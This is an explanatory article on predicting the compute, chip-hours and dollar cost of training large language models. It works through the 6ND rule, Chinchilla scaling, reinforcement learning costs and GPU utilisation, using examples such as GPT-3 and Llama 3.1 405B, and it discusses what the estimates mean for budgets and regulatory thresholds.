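# Predicting the Compute Cost of Training Large Neural Networks, and What the Predictions Mean for Budgets, Access and Governance

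## What it means to train a large model, and why its cost is predicted

A large neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Training one takes an enormous amount of computation, which developers run on specialised chips over weeks or months, and the chips and their electricity cost money. The amount of computation follows fairly directly from the size of the network and the quantity of data, so anyone who knows those two figures can estimate the cost before training starts. Companies use these estimates to plan, and outsiders use them to guess what companies have spent. Since 2023, governments have also used the amount of computation in rules meant for the most powerful models.

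### What happens during training

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A network's parameters start at random values, so before training it produces gibberish. Software prepares the training text by cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens during training.

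Training proceeds in small steps. The software feeds a batch of text through the network, which computes, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. After "the capital of France is", a half-trained network might give "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The software then looks at which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss. For a text of N tokens the loss is

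$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual token, given the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, 0.2 adds about 1.6, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. A second pass runs backwards through the network and works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss. The software moves all the parameters a little in the better direction and takes the next batch. GPT-3's full-size batches held 3.2 million tokens, so the whole training came to roughly 100,000 of these steps.

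Some newer models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The smaller number, called the active parameter count, determines the amount of arithmetic.

Loss falls in a regular way as parameters, data and computation grow, and a formula fitted to that pattern is called a scaling law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how strong a model a given amount of computation will produce, as well as what that computation will cost.

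The first stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text. It yields a base model, which continues a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as highly compute-intensive and post-training as only moderately so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training computation when European legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, but that later stages now use significant amounts. An estimate that covers only pre-training may therefore fall well short of the total for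 a current model.

Confusing the stages can also make cost estimates far too low. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 cost about $10,000. That figure excludes pre-training, which had already produced the model being fine-tuned.

### Operations, speed and the need for many chips

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate. People also use "compute" to mean the hardware.

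Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's V100, a leading graphics processor (GPU) of the time, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second for the arithmetic used in training. No real run reaches that peak, so suppose each chip delivers 30 trillion useful operations per second, or about a quarter of the peak (a share called the utilisation). One chip would then need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand chips could finish in about twelve days if coordinating them took no extra time.

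Training a large model also takes many chips because one chip doesn't have enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes, and training needs several times that for intermediate results. The V100 chip tested in *Predicting the Computational Cost of Deep Learning Models* (Justus, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) had 16 gigabytes. Developers therefore split the network across a group of chips, and give many such groups different slices of each batch. The groups then pool their adjustments so that every copy of the network stays identical. According to Bengio and colleagues, current pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

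Chips wait for data during all that pooling. Justus and colleagues criticised earlier forecasting methods for treating training time as proportional to the number of operations. They argued that this is only approximately true, because chips also move data in and out of memory, carry out other kinds of operation and rarely keep all their cores busy. Their experiments concerned single layers of much smaller networks, but the objection is stronger for a run across thousands of machines. The number of operations gives a lower limit on training time, and forecasters need to estimate separately how much longer the run will take.

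Training also differs from inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Inference needs only the forward pass and doesn't change the parameters, so each token takes less computation than in training. But a developer pays to train a model once and pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of Anthropic's accounts that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Because a company's total computing bill includes both, it is a poor guide to the cost of training any one model.

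### From operations to chip-hours to money

A cost prediction starts with the number of operations needed to train the model. Dividing that number by the speed the chips actually achieve gives chip-hours, usually stated as GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Multiplying the chip-hours by the price of a chip-hour gives the cost. For GPT-3, the 10¹⁰ seconds above are about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost a little over $4 million at an assumed bulk rental price of $1.50 an hour.

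A developer that owns its chips has bought them for several years' use, so an estimator charges only part of the purchase price to the run (the amortised hardware cost) and adds electricity. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied both this method and rental prices to leading models, and found that rental prices gave results about twice as high on average. A rounded estimate for GPT-3 should be about as precise as "a few million dollars". Errors also multiply, so if errors in the operations, the achieved speed and the hourly price each shift the estimate by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 3.4.

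Small academic projects cost far less than this. Justus and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an up-to-date cloud GPU often cost several dollars an hour and that training a network could easily cost thousands of dollars. At $3 an hour, $3,000 buys 1,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one GPU for about six weeks.

At the other end, a recent frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run to date, in constant dollars. The record was below $1 million a decade ago and had reached the hundreds of millions by July 2026. Bengio and colleagues also give a figure in the hundreds of millions, but theirs includes data and skilled labour as well as computation, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The estimates for the newest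 models also call for some caution, because Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Still, 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times what GPT-3 needed.

These prices are for the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, abandoned attempts and generating artificial training data. Research compute includes all of these as well as the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

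### Who needs a prediction, and what a mistake costs

A developer has to decide whether to start a training run and how large to make it. Predicting the cost helps because, as Justus and colleagues explained, someone who knows the likely time and cost beforehand can judge whether the result is worth the money, or change the plan. They added that the same forecast shows how many alternative settings a team can afford to try. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how experiments at a frontier company reduce uncertainty for the people deciding on big training runs before the company commits the compute.

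If the estimate is too low, the developer runs out of chip time or money before the model is finished. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, so some of the work survives. But they usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters on a schedule that assumes a certain length of run, and a run that stops two-thirds of the way through tends to produce a worse model than one planned at that length from the start. If the estimate is too high, the developer trains a smaller model than the budget allowed, or leaves idle some chips it has already paid for.

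Companies risk more money when they commit to spending years ahead. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 listed more than $895 billion in planned spending, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. In the filing, Anthropic also warned that much of its revenue had no long-term contract behind it. The hardware will serve customers as well as train models, so a misjudged training plan would waste only some of it, but a company that has overestimated its needs cannot easily return the chips.

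A university or a start-up has to decide whether it can compete at all. If it has thousands of dollars and a frontier model costs hundreds of millions, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two won't change the decision. Precision matters a good deal more to a team that wants to match what the best models could do a few years ago. The price of doing that falls quickly, because chips improve and because better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that at current trends the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability drops by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year if the decline is even. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years.

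On those numbers, an entrant whose estimate is four times too high misjudges by about a year when it can afford the project. It may drop work it could have done, or build its business on a rival's model and stay dependent on it. Guessing too low is more dangerous for a small organisation, which may spend a whole grant or funding round and have no usable model at the end. The frontier also keeps moving, with the cost of leading runs rising about 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

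Regulators use the first link of the chain, training compute, more than the last. They have to decide which models to cover, preferably before those models reach the public, and a developer can calculate training compute in advance. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using these thresholds as a first filter to find models that may be risky, and then examining those models by other means.

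A compute threshold that is set too low covers many models that pose little danger, which burdens their developers and overstretches the regulator's staff. The regulator's workload is hard to predict even when the threshold is fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A regulator that hired enough staff for 103 models would have far too few for 306.

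Setting the compute threshold too high lets capable models escape it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, used alone, could miss some strong models, and that the company now favours 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the advice is harder to dismiss as self-serving. A rough estimate of compute is good enough for a model far from the threshold, but a model that outsiders put at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, give or take a factor of two, could fall on either side of 10²⁶, and its developer's legal duties would depend on which.

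## Counting the operations a training run needs

The amount of computation in pre-training depends almost entirely on two numbers, the parameters N and the training tokens D. A short rule turns them into the total number of operations, C:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives it for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

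A transformer consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass takes twice as many because it needs two calculations for each parameter. They find how the loss would respond to a change in the parameter and to a change in the number from the previous layer. The software needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token. The software also has to adjust the parameters, but it does this only once per batch of millions of tokens, so the extra operations per token are negligible.

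For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. But published totals are often calculated with the same rule, so counting each operation in a network separately is a better test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals ranged from 1% below 6ND to 10% above it.

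### The count for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model to work through because Meta published nearly everything an estimate needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, so the rule applies directly:

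$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Meta reports the same total, about 120 times GPT-3's. It probably used the same rule, in which case the match confirms the inputs but is only weak evidence for the rule. Elsewhere the paper rounds the training data to about 15 trillion tokens, which would give a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Where the rule miscounts

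The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. This work has no parameters of its own and grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues put the full cost of a forward pass, per token, at

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

where the second term multiplies the number of layers, the length of the passage in tokens (the context) and the width of the network. They dropped that term because it was small in the models they studied. In a network of standard proportions, its size relative to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the width.

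Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of the pre-training on passages of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention adds 34 billion operations per token to a forward pass of 810 billion, or about 4%. The more detailed method of Hoffmann and colleagues counts twice as many operations for attention, which would raise the addition to 8%. The total for the run would rise to between 3.9 and 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which hardly matters for a budget. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, attention would add 67% even on the lower count. Meta used passages that long only in a later stage of pre-training, so applying the maximum context to the whole run would greatly overestimate the compute.

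Differences in how attention is counted may explain why published totals for the same model disagree. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists Llama 3 8B at 9.46 × 10²³ operations, which is 31% more than the 7.2 × 10²³ given by 6ND. A more detailed count that includes attention over 8,192-token passages would add 27% to the 6ND figure. For Qwen2.5-14B, the total in the same table is 5.7 times the 6ND figure, probably because it counts every token as attending over a very long context.

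The rule also overestimates computation for models that use few of their parameters at a time, if N is the total parameter count. In a mixture of experts, the usual design of this kind, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, and the idle blocks do no arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), which tabulates training compute for a range of openly released models, therefore takes N to be the active parameter count. For DeepSeek-V3, using the total count would overstate the computation 18-fold. Even with the active count, the rule can underestimate the computation for these models. The amount of arithmetic in attention depends on layers and width, so it doesn't shrink when fewer blocks are active, and it makes up a larger share of a smaller total.

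Some runs also repeat part of the computation to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. With activation checkpointing, software discards most of these results and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the number of operations per token rises from 6N to 8N, a third more. The repeated work takes chip time but doesn't add to what the model learns. According to Meta's paper, careful use of memory let the company train Llama 3 on 8,192-token passages without activation checkpointing, so the example needs no correction for it.

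### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training uses existing text with a known number of tokens, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text. It produces several attempts at a problem, and software scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The operation count therefore has to include generating the attempts as well as training on them.

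| Work on one token | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generating it | 2N |
| Training on it, forward and backward | 6N |
| Comparing it with a frozen copy of the model, which stops the model drifting too far | 2N |
| Recalculating how probable it was when the model wrote it | 2N |

Generation and training together take 8N operations, the figure that *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds the frozen copy, for a total of 10N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10N or 12N for the same method, depending on whether the software recalculates the old probabilities in a separate pass. It also tests evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters, need no backward pass and take only 2N. Two developers who generate the same number of tokens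 could therefore differ sixfold in operations.

These figures assume that the model trains on everything it generates, but often it doesn't. If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, comparing them teaches the model nothing, so many methods discard the whole group. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts generation and training separately, at 2N operations per token for generation and 6N for training. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does the same for an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts over many steps, and finds that generation made up 89% of all the operations. That share implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on, and that the run took about 55N operations for each token used in training, including generation.

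The number of tokens is also hard to predict, because the length of the answers depends on the model and changes as it learns. In one experiment in *SFT-then-RL*, a model of about 7 billion parameters went through 50 training steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem. The answers averaged 4,200 tokens, so the run produced 215 million tokens and took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Another training method in the same paper produced answers averaging 3,000 tokens, a length that would have reduced the number of operations by 29%. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) had to measure the length of the agent's transcripts in every round of training to calculate the compute, since longer transcripts also require more attention operations per token. A developer can limit the compute by capping the length of answers and the number of steps, but then has to guess whether the model will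 learn enough within those limits.

For some time such errors barely affected the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much computation as its pre-training. A twofold error in the reinforcement learning estimate would therefore change the total by less than 4%. But the paper also notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. If reinforcement learning reaches half of a run's compute, the same twofold error would change the total by 50%. Meta chose simpler post-training methods for Llama 3.1 405B, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations is probably close to the total for the whole model.

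### Choosing the size of the model and the amount of data

A developer often starts from the budget, since it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Under the 6ND rule a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model has to train on less text. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the loss:

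$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Using the whole computation budget on parameters shrinks the second term but leaves the third large. The best split is the one where shifting a little computation between parameters and training, in either direction, no longer lowers the total loss.

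With these exponents, the best model size grows roughly as C to the power 0.46 and the best amount of data as C to the power 0.54. Two other analyses in the same paper gave almost exactly 0.5 for both. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. Given ten times as much compute, they recommend making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 3.2 times.

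DeepMind tested the disagreement. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same computation, the company trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. It also took about a quarter of the computation to run.

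Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they trained every model on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each step. Their losses for smaller amounts of data therefore came from unfinished runs, which made training on less data seem less effective than it was. They also relied on very small models and, when measuring model size, left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. This omission matters little for large models, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) calculates that it understates the size of a 5-million-parameter model by 94%, compared with 8% for a 900-million-parameter model. Because the error varies with model size, it gives the fitted trend line the wrong slope.

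Practitioners have boiled the Chinchilla result down to about 20 tokens per parameter. That makes D equal to 20N and C equal to 120N². A budget of 7 × 10²³ operations then gives

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{7 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 76 \text{ billion}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.5 \text{ trillion}$$

For the same budget, the fitted formula instead predicts the lowest loss at about 35 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, or nearly 95 tokens per parameter. But the predicted loss is 1.924 for this model and 1.930 for the larger one, so the choice makes very little difference. Meta also found that loss changes little near the optimum, and that the choice of model size matters less as the budget grows. Its own scaling law, fitted to runs of up to 10²² operations, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the largest Llama, and Meta was comfortable choosing 405 billion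 parameters. The final model was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual ratio.

### Why developers now train smaller models on more data

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. That ratio doesn't account for the cost of using the model. Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so a developer that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer to make up for its size.

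The loss formula gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. Suppose the developer uses its 7 × 10²³ operations to train a model with only 8 billion parameters. That allows 14.6 trillion training tokens, and the predicted loss is 1.949, about 1% worse than that of the 76-billion-parameter model. A model trained at the 20-to-1 ratio could have reached the same loss with 59 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10²³ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 2.8 × 10²³ more operations to train than the 59-billion-parameter one, but about 10¹¹ fewer for every token it later processes. Its total for training and use becomes lower after 2.7 trillion tokens, which ten million users would process in nine months at 1,000 tokens a day each. These figures are only indicative, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens.

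Those 8 billion parameters and 14.6 trillion tokens are close to Meta's choices for Llama 3 8B. According to Meta's paper, the company trained its smaller models far beyond the compute-optimal point because they then perform better for a given inference budget. The Chinese company Alibaba went further with Qwen3-8B, training it on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter, according to *UberWeb*. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters.

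Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate when they don't know how many tokens a model was trained on. Someone who knew only that Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, would have underestimated its training compute by a factor of 225.

### How well small runs predict large ones

The best public evidence on forecasting loss comes from Delphi, a set of 88 models that the open research project Marin trained with a single recipe. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the design. Marin fitted its forecasts to 81 small runs at seven compute budgets, the largest about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, and tested them on seven larger runs. The largest test run trained a model with 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations, roughly 300 times as many as the largest run in the fit. Marin registered its forecast for this run in advance, and the final loss was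 within 0.2% of the forecast, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

A forecast like that depends on the method as well as on good small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on the seven larger runs. Marin's forecasts missed the loss by 0.018 on average, while a standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss difference of only 0.019 between the 76-billion and 8-billion-parameter models above, so an error of 0.149 would be too large to guide most of the choices a developer wants the forecast for. A machine-learning method that corrected the Chinchilla formula did best, with an average error of 0.009, though it missed by 0.032 on the largest run.

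Marin later repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, investigated why other teams have had less success. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters many times with different hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer fixes before training. When they tried only four configurations at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found one that predicted poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, and a badly tuned small model makes the whole trend misleading. This much tuning is practical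 because one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Still, when the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The main cause was the constant term, the 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula, which small runs barely constrain.

Buyers and regulators care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but test scores are harder to forecast than loss. A small model may get every question in a difficult test wrong, which leaves no trend to extend to larger models. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Meta first used small runs to predict the probability the large model would give to the correct answers, then used a second curve to convert that probability into a score. For the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions,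 the forecast was only slightly below the real score, even though Llama 3.1 405B took 3,800 times more computation than the largest of the small runs. Meta shows the result for only that test, so it may not be typical.

Broader studies give a better idea of the usual error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted scores directly from compute, with an average error of less than 3 percentage points. But the larger models it tested used at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, and it left out small runs that scored close to chance. Across 66 tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for standard curves and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the predictions. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives hints of varying strength to small models that would otherwise fail everything. It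 fits one curve to compute and hint level together, then uses that curve to predict scores without hints.

All these methods need a series of runs from the same developer. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used models from across the field to estimate what score is achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated another 2,400 themselves, all of them openly released. Different teams had post-trained many of these models. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. The curve therefore describes what the best teams achieve with that compute, and most teams will score lower.

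At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to the models of one period and checking them against those of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This doesn't mean that the curve predicts scores to within two points, because the figure refers only to how many models fall below it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute, so knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. The test covered only budgets that both periods had in common, so it shows that the curves hold for some months, but not how well they would do on a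 budget larger than any before.

Mathematics was the clearest exception, because newer models kept scoring above the curve. In a separate analysis by model size, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies on factual knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A compute budget predicts a model's knowledge much better than its mathematical ability, where better training methods have mattered more.

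Forecasts for reinforcement learning reach less far. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems it solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. The uncertainty in the ceiling was about 0.02, based on three repeated runs. This was only a twofold extrapolation, compared with 300-fold for Delphi's loss. The curve also holds for only one training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61,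 and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A developer therefore has to pay for a substantial part of the run before it can predict how much the rest will improve the score.

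## Predicting how long the hardware will take

Large runs usually take two to three times as long as they would if the chips worked at their published peak speed. Forecasters allow for this with the utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful training operations:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600}$$

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the 6ND rule, and Meta trained it on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the formula gives

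$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{(989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40 \times 3{,}600} \approx 26.7 \text{ million H100-hours}$$

Meta disclosed about 30.8 million chip-hours, 15% more than predicted, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. *Charon* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that the run used 16,000 chips, so it would have taken about 80 days if all of them ran throughout.

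### Why chips run below their peak speed

Before a chip can do arithmetic on a number, it has to fetch that number from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it reaches its peak speed only if it performs roughly 295 operations for each byte. Multiplying two large grids of numbers can meet that condition, because the chip uses each number many times. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, so the processing cores are idle nearly all the time.

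Chips also spend time waiting for data from each other. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work, each with its own pattern of data exchange. In data parallelism, copies of the network pool their adjustments once per step. Tensor parallelism splits individual grids of parameters across chips, which must then exchange results within every layer. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the experts selected for it.

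Software can hide much of this traffic by sending data while the chips calculate. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time the unhidden traffic took when eight chips trained two small language models. It took 11% and 17% of the running time on Nvidia V100s, and about 30% for both models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The same model can therefore get quite different utilisation from different hardware, even at this small scale.

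Pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different chips, adds idle time of another kind. The chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first small batch of text has passed through all the earlier ones, and the chips with the first layers then wait for the backward pass to return. With p stages and m small batches in each step, a simple schedule leaves every chip idle for this share of the time:

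$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With eight pipeline stages and 32 small batches, chips sit idle 18% of the time. Doubling the number of small batches cuts this to 10%, but a developer can't keep adding them without making the whole batch larger or each small batch too small to keep a chip busy.

Because all the chips have to finish a step together, one slow chip can hold up thousands. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Alibaba in which one GPU overheated and lowered its clock speed. Each step then took 6.38 seconds instead of 5.63, until engineers removed the chip. Small-scale health checks had missed the fault because they didn't work the machine hard enough to overheat it. Mixture-of-experts models can slow down even without a fault, because some experts receive more tokens than others. Early in training, this imbalance can lengthen a step by more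 than 5%.

When a chip fails outright, the run stops. The software goes back to the last saved copy of the parameters and repeats the work done since then. If an average chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 16,000 would lose one about every three hours. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save also takes time.

Finally, a developer may accept slower training to fit the model into memory. Xi and colleagues measured one workload under several settings:

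| Setting | Seconds per step | Change in time | Peak memory per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.62 | | 133.8 GB |
| Recompute intermediate results instead of storing them | 7.07 | +26% | 98.1 GB |
| Keep the optimiser's data in the host computer's memory | 11.98 | +113% | 112.1 GB |
| Turn off FlashAttention, a faster program for attention | 7.74 | +38% | 135.2 GB |
| Stop overlapping transfers between stages with calculation | 5.71 | +2% | 133.7 GB |

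The 26% for recomputation is somewhat less than the extra third expected from the operation count, perhaps because recomputation doesn't lengthen the part of each step spent waiting.

### Utilisation in real runs

*A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) gives figures for a large run that appears to be Meta's. The chips ran at 38 to 41% utilisation, depending on how the developers divided the work, and about 90% of the time was effective training time. The reported length is 54 days, which could be only part of the 80 days calculated above.

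These figures explain most of the gap in the Llama estimate. The utilisation of 38 to 41% applies only while training is advancing. If failures and restarts take up 10% of the time, the average over the whole period falls to between 34 and 37%. Dividing the estimate of 26.7 million hours by 0.9 raises it to 29.6 million. The 6ND rule also leaves out about 4% of the operations, all of them in attention, and adding these brings the total to 30.9 million. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match with Meta's 30.8 million, because 40% was a round guess and Meta's total may include work outside pre-training. Even so, the comparison shows that an estimator should multiply a published utilisation by the share of time the run was advancing.

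Published utilisation figures also differ in what they count as useful work. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 takes 1,024 high-end GPUs 34 days, or about 836,000 GPU-hours. If the GPUs are Nvidia A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the 6ND total implies 34% utilisation. If the software repeats the forward pass to save memory, the chips perform 8N operations per token, and the same run uses 45% of their peak. Combining the 45% figure with the 6ND rule would underestimate the hours by a quarter.

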